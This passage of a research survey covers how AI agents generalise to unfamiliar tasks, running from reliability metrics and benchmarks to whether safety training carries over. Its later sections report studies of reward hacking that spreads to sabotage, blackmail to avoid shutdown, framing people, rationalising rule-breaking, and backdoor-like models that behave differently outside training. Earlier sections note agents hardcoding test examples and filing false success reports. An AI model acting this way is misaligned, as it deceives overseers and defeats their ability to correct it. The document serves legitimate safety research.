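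*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, in the October release, OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of the 4,000 it attempted. At the time of the article, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, though repairs are common in advanced mathematics. Anyone who relies on a model's answer to an open problem therefore needs a way to tell whether it is correct.

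But much of the model's skill did carry over to unfamiliar work, since blind search could not have produced the proofs. Leech and colleagues put the average cost of each October result at very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computation, too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used for an earlier result. If the failed attempts cost about the same, each success required around eleven attempts. There are far too many possible proofs for a checker to find a valid one among random strings, so the model had to propose good steps on a problem that nobody had solved.

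Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything with a definite test. In security work, a model can test whether an attack on a program succeeds, but the program's response doesn't show whether its owner agreed to the attack. The model's ability to improve through repeated testing can therefore grow without it becoming any better at respecting limits such as the owner's consent.

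### When is a problem outside the distribution?

Saying that a problem was "outside the training distribution" explains little if people say it only after a model fails. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle but made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web. This may be true, but their evidence for it was the failure itself. If Claude had succeeded, they could have concluded that such puzzles were common, so the explanation doesn't predict whether a model will succeed or fail.

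Critics and defenders of language models can both explain away evidence against their views. A critic can explain every success by saying that something similar must have been in the training data. A defender can dismiss every failure as a badly designed test, then treat the next success as proof of general reasoning. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics respond to each achievement by saying that nobody had doubted it and naming a new one that would impress them. This complaint is fair when people change their test afterwards, but it doesn't apply to someone who has said all along that reliability was the problem.

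Researchers can test a claim about unfamiliar problems if they define "unfamiliar" before they see the results. Zhao and colleagues created all their training data, so they could define it exactly. The researchers who removed drawings from CLIP's training images could define it almost exactly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, for commercial models, nobody outside the companies can measure how far a question is from the training data. Researchers can instead write new problems and keep them secret.

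ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, uses this approach. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep some test puzzles private. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the first version. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% within the contest's cost limit and 88% with far more computation.

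In 2025, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, after checking that at least two people could solve each puzzle. At first, reasoning models solved only a few percent of the puzzles. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was solving more than 50%.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these gains, since the test puzzles were private. But o3 had trained on many of the public puzzles, so the format and general kind of rule were familiar, though each rule was new. The sharp drop on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that part of the earlier success was specific to the first version. Scores then recovered quickly, which suggests that such a drop can be a poor predictor of how models will perform a year later.

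Calling a problem "unfamiliar" requires specifying what is new about it: the rule, the combination of known operations, the length of the task, the format, or the lack of any known solution. Models can perform very differently on each. For example, a model may help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still lose track of a list of moves, so its success at the first task is a poor guide to how often it will do the second correctly.

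## 2024–2026: how reliably language-model agents work in unfamiliar settings

A model looking for a proof can make hundreds of attempts and keep one that passes the checker, but an agent that issues refunds or changes a server's settings usually gets one attempt, and the result takes effect at once. People who rely on such an agent need to know how consistently it does the same job correctly, which its average success rate does not measure.

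### What an average hides

Suppose two agents each succeed in 50% of their attempts at the same tasks. Agent A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while Agent B solves each task in half of its attempts. Pass^k, a measure from the customer-service test τ-bench (2024), is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k independent attempts. Pass@k is the share that it completes at least once in k attempts.

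| | Average success | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 0.5⁴ = 6.25% | 93.75% |

An operator can find out which tasks agent A handles and give it only those. The operator cannot trust agent B to work alone on anything important. But if there is a dependable way to check answers, agent B is the better choice, because at least one of its four attempts will nearly always be correct.

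Confirming that an agent is highly reliable takes many trials. If an agent fails at rate p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is about 3/p. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure, and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. At the same confidence level, five successes in five trials show only that the rate is below about 45%.

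The rule holds only for cases like those in the trials. Three hundred runs without a failure on one company's network don't establish an upper limit on the failure rate on another company's network, or against an attacker, who can look for the cases that fail.

### Chance or inability

An agent that fails at an unfamiliar task might succeed at it on the next run, so the unfamiliarity may not be the cause of the failure. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) measured how often the same model both fails and succeeds at the same task. It used data from Toolathlon, a public test in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as email, calendars and online shops. Lee had three complete runs for 2,286 combinations of model and task.

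| Successes in three runs | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 12.5% |

These counts give an average success rate of 23.6% and a pass^3 of 12.5%, so the models did only about half as well by the stricter measure. However, only about 15% of the failed runs came from a model that solved the same task on another run. The true share of failures due to chance is probably higher, because a model that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail all three runs 51% of the time.

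An agent may fail a task consistently because the task is hard, not because it is unfamiliar. Researchers can separate these causes by testing the agent several times on a familiar task and on an altered version of similar difficulty. If the agent solves the original in all five runs and the altered version in none, the alteration probably caused the failures. If it solves each version in three of five runs, there is no sign that the alteration mattered.

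Lee also examined when runs go wrong. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, and measured how closely each run kept to that list. Successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task looked alike for the first half and differed clearly only near the end. After an agent called a tool that was not on the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to also be off the list.

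Lee concludes that this drift causes the failures. The evidence also fits the opposite order, in which an agent makes a mistake and then turns to unusual tools to recover. Either way, the drift is a useful warning. Lee estimates that restarting the worst-matching third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. But the list comes from earlier successes at the same task, so this method cannot help with a task that no agent has solved.

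### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran the same tasks repeatedly and also altered them. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total.

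*Consistency* is how similar an agent's results are when it repeats a task. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

With five runs, an agent scores 1 for five successes or five failures, 0.36 for four successes, and 0.04 for three. Agent A from the example above would score 1. Agent B would average 0.2, because coin tosses sometimes come out mostly the same way. Other measures compare an agent's actions and resource use across runs.

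*Robustness* is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The changed conditions were random tool failures, different date formats and field names, and rephrased instructions.

*Predictability* concerns the confidence an agent states after finishing a task. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which results are wrong. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure.

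*Safety* combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violations do. The researchers left it out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but very harmful violation.

Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Consistency remained low. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many were still sensitive to rephrased instructions. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

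An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score under this formula. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, while its pass^4 rises from 0.01% to 6.25%. An operator would say the model had become more reliable. The high scores for constant failure may also help explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The formula separates reliability from accuracy, as they intended, but part of the slow progress in consistency may come from models moving from constant failure to occasional success.

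Errors in a test can also make agents look unreliable. Earlier research had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose and the agents' confidence matched their results better.

The study covers two tests, each using one way of connecting the models to tools. *Key Findings*, the project's public summary, warns that the same agent can be reliable on one kind of task and unreliable on another. The altered conditions were also mild. An agent that copes with a renamed field may still fail with software that works entirely differently.

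### Practice in one environment, work in another

Developers improve agents largely through reinforcement learning in simulated environments, so it matters whether the skills carry over to other environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five: a web shop, a search engine for answering questions, a game about crafting items, a simulated household and a grid world. The larger model's scores changed as follows, in points.

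| Training environment | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four | Worst and best change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 / +12.2 |
| Search | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 / +18.5 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 | +1.0 / +11.0 |
| Household | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 / +5.9 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 / +5.6 |

Training raised the larger model's scores by an average of 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3 points elsewhere. The smaller model gained 51 and 3 points. Training can also damage a skill that a model already had. For example, practice in the grid world cut the larger model's web-shop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

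Harder tasks in a familiar environment were much less of a problem. Training only on easy web-shop tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. What the agents learned apparently depended more on the environment than on the difficulty of the task. Xi and colleagues attribute the weak transfer between environments to differences in the background knowledge required, what the agent sees and the commands it can give.

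Training in several environments, in sequence or mixed together, improved results across them with little forgetting. Image models similarly did much better on drawings once their training data included drawings. Larger models trained in many more environments may transfer better than these two, but an operator would still have to test them on the software they will use.

### Agents built from two examples

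Some agents now build other agents from a user's description. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built this way work on cases that the builder has not seen. For ten of its tasks, such as translating scientific papers or repairing software bugs, the builder received a written requirement and two example cases, which it could use to test its work while building. The finished agent then ran on six hidden cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out, and a language model graded the results from 0 to 100.

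Five models built 50 agents, which averaged 11.2 on hidden cases. Eleven of them scored at least 90 on the examples by the end of development but averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of the eleven had its two examples written directly into its code.

The researchers traced 270 hidden-case runs from all of the built agents, not just the eleven. Of these, 58.1% produced no valid result, nearly always because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time. If the same share of all runs failed and scored zero, the remaining runs averaged about 27 out of 100. Execution failures would then explain a large part of the low scores, but agents that ran still missed most of what was required.

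A second experiment supports this. The researchers had new agents built for all ten tasks and allowed two and a half times as long for each case. These agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases. A third of the hidden-case runs still produced no valid result, which implies an average of about 47 for the rest. Some of the crashes may be failures to generalise, because an agent that scores 90 on its examples can clearly run, and something in the hidden cases may have stopped it.

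Unfamiliar requirements explain only part of the gap. In five other tasks, the builder tried to improve a working agent, and the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In one of these tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote separate instructions for each type of problem in the visible cases and used keywords to choose between them. This shortcut raised the score on visible cases by 59.4 points and lowered it on hidden cases by 15.1.

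Scores also depend partly on chance: three attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at the same building task scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5, so one attempt is weak evidence of which builder is best. The builders tested did not include the strongest models available by late 2026. A builder's own account is not fully reliable either, since 6 of the 42 final reports on newly built agents claimed successes that the builder's records contradicted.

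### Agents that can work for longer

Measurements by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, are much more favourable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

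An agent that broke down whenever something unexpected happened could hardly complete such long tasks. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This need not conflict with the Princeton study, because the two use "reliability" differently. An agent that recovers from more of its mistakes will finish more long tasks, which raises its average success rate. The Princeton measures compare repeated runs of one task, and those results can still vary even as the average rises.

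A 50% horizon also does not distinguish agent A from agent B, and most operators need a success rate much higher than 50%. As a rough guide, if an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, its chance of completing a t-hour task is 0.5^(t/27).

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
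| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

Real agents may not follow this curve, and METR also reports 80% horizons. But if they do follow it, every figure in the table grows at the same rate, so a tenfold rise in the 50% horizon would also raise the 99% horizon tenfold. The length of the tasks an agent can do dependably could therefore grow quickly even if its consistency improves slowly.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions about how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30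 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Much of the progress is on tasks that a program can check, which are also the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning. METR also included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizons are good evidence of skill at long software tasks, but weaker evidence about work whose results nobody can quickly check.

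### Turning unfamiliar tasks into familiar ones

Wang and colleagues, who define unfamiliarity separately for each training stage (see the first section), argue that tools can overcome limits that no amount of training can. For example, changing a model's weights cannot supply a fact from a private document that was never used in training, but an agent can look the fact up. An agent can also run a program to do an exact calculation, break a strange request into ordinary parts, or pass the case to a person.

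An agent that has never encountered a company's internal software can still read the manual, try a command, and correct it after reading the error message. Reading manuals and correcting errors are familiar activities, which could help explain why agents complete long tasks that differ in many details from their training.

Formally, let R be the set of inputs that a model can handle after any practical change to its weights, and let E be the set of inputs for which some sequence of tool uses leads to a good enough answer. With tools, the model can handle inputs in either set. Their union, R ∪ E, is larger than R whenever the tools supply something that the weights cannot.

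Wang and colleagues call this result tautological. It also ignores whether the agent would choose a successful sequence, because E contains every input for which one exists. Choosing the right tool is a learned skill that can fail in an unfamiliar setting. If an agent realises 80% of the time that it needs to look something up, finds the right page in 90% of those cases, and applies it correctly in 90% of the cases where it finds the page, it succeeds about 65% of the time. When it does not realise that it lacks a fact, it may give a confident wrong answer.

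For this reason, Wang and colleagues propose a system that not only has access to tools but also diagnoses what is unfamiliar about a case, chooses between several responses, checks the result and tries again if the check fails. The builders in *AgentSWE* already had part of this, since they could run their work and receive feedback, but the feedback often did not help. In eight of ten attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to add features to existing software, the final version still violated a requirement named in the feedback.

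### Finding security flaws in software

Vulnerability detection, the search for flaws that an attacker could exploit, shows that a system can score well on tests without being useful in practice. The first neural detectors were classifiers that labelled pieces of code as vulnerable or safe. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) found that the detectors' performance fell by more than half under realistic conditions. Earlier datasets contained duplicates and an unrealistic share of vulnerable code, and the classifiers had often learned irrelevant clues such as variable names.

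Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, PrimeVul, with more accurate labels, fewer duplicates and test examples newer than the training examples. A model with 7 billion weights had an F1 score of 68% on an older dataset and 3% on PrimeVul. As with malware detectors, much of the earlier success had come from how researchers assembled the data. The drop does not measure distribution shift alone, because wrong labels and duplicates had also inflated the old score.

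General-purpose language models can explain a suspected flaw instead of only labelling the code, but their findings vary between runs. In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 a section of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code containing a flaw he already knew about. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs and produced 28 false reports. At those rates, 25 runs would have an 88% chance of finding the flaw at least once but also produce about seven false alarms for a person to investigate. In a related test with more code, o3 found a previously unknown flaw. By late 2026 o3 was an old model, so these figures illustrate the problem rather than the current hit rate.

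Agents can reduce false alarms by running the program and trying to trigger the flaw. Building an agent to do this is difficult. In one *AgentSWE* task, the five builders had to create an agent that validates vulnerabilities with the owner's permission, and their agents scored 0, 0, 0, 14 and 14 out of 100.

Agents also miss many ordinary bugs. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) gave 15 agents up to eight hours per task to find and fix bugs in interactive software. The best agent, Grok 4.6, completed 59.0% of the tasks, and nine of the 15 completed fewer than half. Nearly all failures came from not fixing the target bug, and the agents rarely broke features that already worked. Security agents also have to find problems that nobody has pointed out, although the bugs in this test were not security flaws.

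Attackers and defenders need different kinds of reliability from such agents. An attacker can succeed with one usable flaw, so pass@k is the relevant measure, but a defender wants to find every flaw. If a program has 20 flaws and an agent has a 90% chance of finding each, one run will find all 20 only 12% of the time. If the misses are random, three independent runs raise that to 98%. But if the agent misses a flaw because that kind of flaw is unfamiliar, more runs will probably miss it too, and the defender needs a different method.

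## 2023–2026: whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks

An agent that looks for security flaws has to stay within the systems it has permission to test, and its owner needs that restraint to carry over to new networks along with the skill. One hypothesis from 2023 is that restraint often lags behind skill because safety training covers fewer kinds of situation than general training. If that were the only cause, broader safety training would fix it. But safe behaviour may also be inherently harder to generalise, as Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*

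### Small changes in the task, large changes in the safe action

Suppose a drone has to fly to a target, and tasks differ only in the target's direction. If safety does not matter, the best heading is straight at the target, so moving the target by 2° changes the best heading by 2°. Now suppose a wide tower stands straight ahead, and the drone must head at least 10° to the left or right to pass it safely. The shortest safe route starts 10° to the left for a target 1° left of centre and 10° to the right for a target 1° right of centre, so moving the target by 2° can change the best heading by 20°.

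The *Lipschitz constant* L is the largest such ratio over all pairs of tasks:

L = largest value of (difference between the right actions) / (difference between the tasks).

If these two targets are the only tasks, L is 1 without the tower and 10 with it.

An agent that knows the right action for one task can be sure only that the right action for a task at distance δ differs by at most L × δ. If L is ten times larger, the training tasks must be ten times closer together to give the same guarantee. That takes about ten times as many tasks if they vary in one respect, and about 1,000 times as many if they vary in three.

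This is a worst case, and a steep rule can be easy to learn. "Multiply by 100" has a Lipschitz constant of 100, but a straight-line model can learn it from two examples. A higher constant therefore suggests that a rule will be harder to learn, but doesn't prove it. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on earlier theory for this link.

### The result for linear control

Their theorem concerns one of the simplest kinds of agent, a controller for a system that obeys

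next x = A x + B u + D w.

Here x is the system's deviation from where it should be, u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance. The matrix Q represents the task by setting the cost of each deviation, and a fixed matrix R sets the cost of acting. The ordinary controller minimises the expected cost when disturbances are random. The safe controller minimises the worst-case cost when an adversary chooses disturbances within a fixed total size. Both controllers act in proportion to the deviation, u = K x, and the theorem compares how sharply K changes with Q for the two controllers.

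With only one variable, we can work out both controllers by hand. We set A to 0.1, so that a tenth of any deviation remains at the next step, and set B, D and R to 1. The table shows the strength of each controller's response, ignoring its sign.

| Cost of deviations, Q | Ordinary response | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
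| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The ordinary controller only has to handle the tenth that survives. When Q is small, the worst disturbance pushes the same way at every step, so a deviation now signals another push. The safe controller therefore reacts much more strongly. Its response covers its whole range in the first 9% of the tasks and then stays constant. Its Lipschitz constant is 1.11, 11 times that of the ordinary controller.

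Suppose an agent trains only on tasks with Q of 0.1 or more. The safe response to all of them is 0.100, so the agent can copy it perfectly. If it gives the same response when Q is 0.02, it will be far off, because the safe response there is 0.022.

For systems with many variables, Slutzky and colleagues proved that

L_safe ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × L_ordinary,

where ‖A‖ is the most by which the matrix A can stretch a vector. The number α is at most 1, and equals 1 in the one-variable case. The factor in front of L_ordinary grows without limit as A shrinks. In the example it is 1.67, well below the true ratio of 11. With A at 0.2 it is only 0.83, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe rule is steeper, although it is in fact six times as steep.

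The proof has three conditions. The system must settle quickly on its own, which in the example means A is below 0.26. The matrices must be symmetric and give the same product in either order, which lets the proof draw on one-variable problems. The third condition excludes some degenerate cases. In simulations with four variables, the safe rule was consistently steeper even when these conditions did not hold. With ten variables, the agent matched both teachers exactly on the training tasks, but its error on new tasks was about 89 times as large when it copied the safe teacher as when it copied the other one.

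### Drones and customer records

Slutzky and colleagues then tested neural networks, starting with three teachers trained to fly a simulated drone to a target. One had no safety requirement, one had to avoid 25 forbidden cubes, and one had to withstand an adversary that pushed the drone with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. The researchers trained student networks to copy each teacher's flights to 30 targets and tested the students on 10 new ones.

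In the second experiment, GPT-5.2 worked on customer records in a web browser, and a Llama model with 1 billion weights learned to copy it. The safe version of GPT-5.2 had seven rules in its prompt. For example, it had to warn the user before saving personal information or entering a phone number that did not have ten digits. The Llama model trained on 24 kinds of task and was tested on 6 others.

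| Student's teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, ignores safety | 0.6% | 5% |
| Drone, avoids forbidden cubes | 0.8% | 12% |
| Drone, withstands pushes | 0.8% | 14% |
| Records, ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Records, follows the safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |

For the drones, the error is the typical difference between the student's action and the teacher's, as a share of the teacher's action (the square root of the researchers' own score). For the records, it is the share of steps where the student's action did not exactly match the teacher's. Neither figure measures accidents, and a 12% difference in rotor commands may be harmless in open air but cause a crash beside a forbidden cube.

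The records experiment is consistent with the student failing to carry over the warnings. The safety rules made the safe teacher take about 14% more steps than the ordinary one, so about 12% of its steps were extra. On new tasks, the safe student's error was 9 points higher than the ordinary student's, which is roughly what we would expect if it missed most of the warnings. However, the overall score does not separate warnings from other actions.

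The student had to infer the rules from examples, whereas companies usually give their agents written rules. The teacher had the student's missing rules in its prompt and applied them across all 30 kinds of task, well enough to serve as the model of safe conduct. The experiment is therefore evidence that a small model struggles to infer safety rules from demonstrations, but not that a large model will struggle to apply rules it can read.

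The theorem gives even less direct support to claims about language models, because it covers only linear systems and one kind of safety. It proves that, in those systems, safety can make the right action depend more sharply on the task, even after perfect training. Whether the same holds for a language model depends on how people describe the task. A rule such as "ask before changing anything the client does not own" stays the same from one network to the next, though the actions it requires vary greatly. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the relation between a task and the safe way to do it, much as a different encoding fixed the copying network of the 1990s.

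### Good behaviour in chats, bad behaviour with tools

In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a large language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users. After the researchers applied ordinary safety training with chat-style requests, the model behaved well in chat tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

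The good behaviour stayed within chats, while the bad behaviour spread from cheating on tests to sabotage. The way training works can explain both results. Rewarding a behaviour strengthens whatever made it more likely. For a cheat, that may include a general disregard for what the developers want, while for a polite refusal in a chat, it may be a habit specific to chats. The training examples don't show how widely the model should apply the lesson in either case.

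Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. A plausible reason is that rewarding cheating that is permitted does not strengthen a disregard for the developers' wishes.

The permission may have to be present while the model is learning to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a model could acquire it beforehand, by training one on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described this kind of cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then practised on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. Training on the documents did not prevent the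 wider misconduct.

### Training on advice and principles

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They concluded that misconduct in these tests came largely from a gap in safety training, which for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They suggest that in such gaps a model falls back on what it learned from predicting text, including stories about dangerous AI.

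Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
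| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, without using tools. These data worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data, and the model trained on them also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on test-like dilemmas reduced misconduct on the test but not on the audit's held-out measures, so the test became a worse guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

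The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. As part of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19%.

The advice data resembled the test more than their format suggests, because in both, someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well gives stronger evidence that safe behaviour carries over to very different tasks. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Even adding tool descriptions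 to chat exercises that did not need them made the model improve faster on the agentic tests.

Similar evidence exists for other kinds of misconduct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

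Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey (2026) gave a less favourable assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an insider's judgement, not an experiment, but it covers more than a few chosen tests. It is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training transfers a long way but that the most obvious method, practising on cases like the test, did not. They do not fully understand why their better methods work, so developers still have to test each one.

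### When later training rewards breaking the rules

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They first taught it a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming a test, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

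After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, while the models with a constitution did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted for about as long, so that rule did not cause the delay.

The constitution had more effect on the models' written reasoning than on their final behaviour. The trained models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the argument was that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". A model can therefore keep a rule in its reasoning while learning to argue that it does not apply.

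Rewards for cheating on programming tasks had a similar effect. The original model's cheating rate on one test rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a constitution also learned to cheat. But these models still cheated less than the original on short written tasks unlike the programming exercises, so their earlier training still had some effect on tasks the new rewards didn't cover.

Khursheed and colleagues also found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference, which seems to conflict with the results on advice. But the constitution that based its rules on a value derived all of them from support for America. That is a strange reason to avoid harm, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether better reasons would make a difference.

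### Models built to pass training and fail elsewhere

In these studies, researchers could see the failure because they tested the models outside the training tasks. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models whose training scores rise while their behaviour elsewhere gets worse.

In one experiment, a small language model learned to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Each question could be labelled "A" or "B". "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. At first the model chose each character about half the time and got 40% right under either label. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, it got 63% of those right and none of the questions labelled B. The questions were the same under both labels,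 so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed.

A simple model of the training explains this. Let wᵢ be the probability of choosing character i, rᵢ that character's average reward in training and r̄ the average over both. Training changes the score that determines wᵢ at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄).

Suppose Alice is right on 60% of the training questions, Bob refuses them all, and each has a probability of 0.5. The average reward is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The formula does not include behaviour on questions labelled B, so training will favour Alice whatever Alice does on them.

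Larger versions had the same weakness. With six labels, training on any three made the model refuse questions under the other three. When the labels were years, training the model on 2025 left it performing poorly on 2026 and 2027, and then training it on 2026 did not help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on current tasks would find it failing again each year.

The researchers built these refusals into the models and acknowledge that natural failures may look different. The models prove that good training results can coexist with complete failure elsewhere, but they do not show how often this happens. However, cues other than an explicit label could also separate training from use, and current models can often distinguish tests from real work. A security agent that respected its limits only in simulated networks would pass every simulated test.

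### Recognising unfamiliar cases and asking for help

If developers cannot train agents for every situation, agents might instead recognise unfamiliar ones and act cautiously. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered table and then finds a vase there. Its training data do not show whether it may break the vase, so getting better at making coffee will not help. It has to ask someone, or do nothing until help arrives.

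Plaut and collaborators tested this on the video game whose agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. The agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of an attempt, and the researchers compared methods for deciding when to do so. Some sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than choosing at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask for help. They may have failed because moving a small yellow coin changes the image very little.

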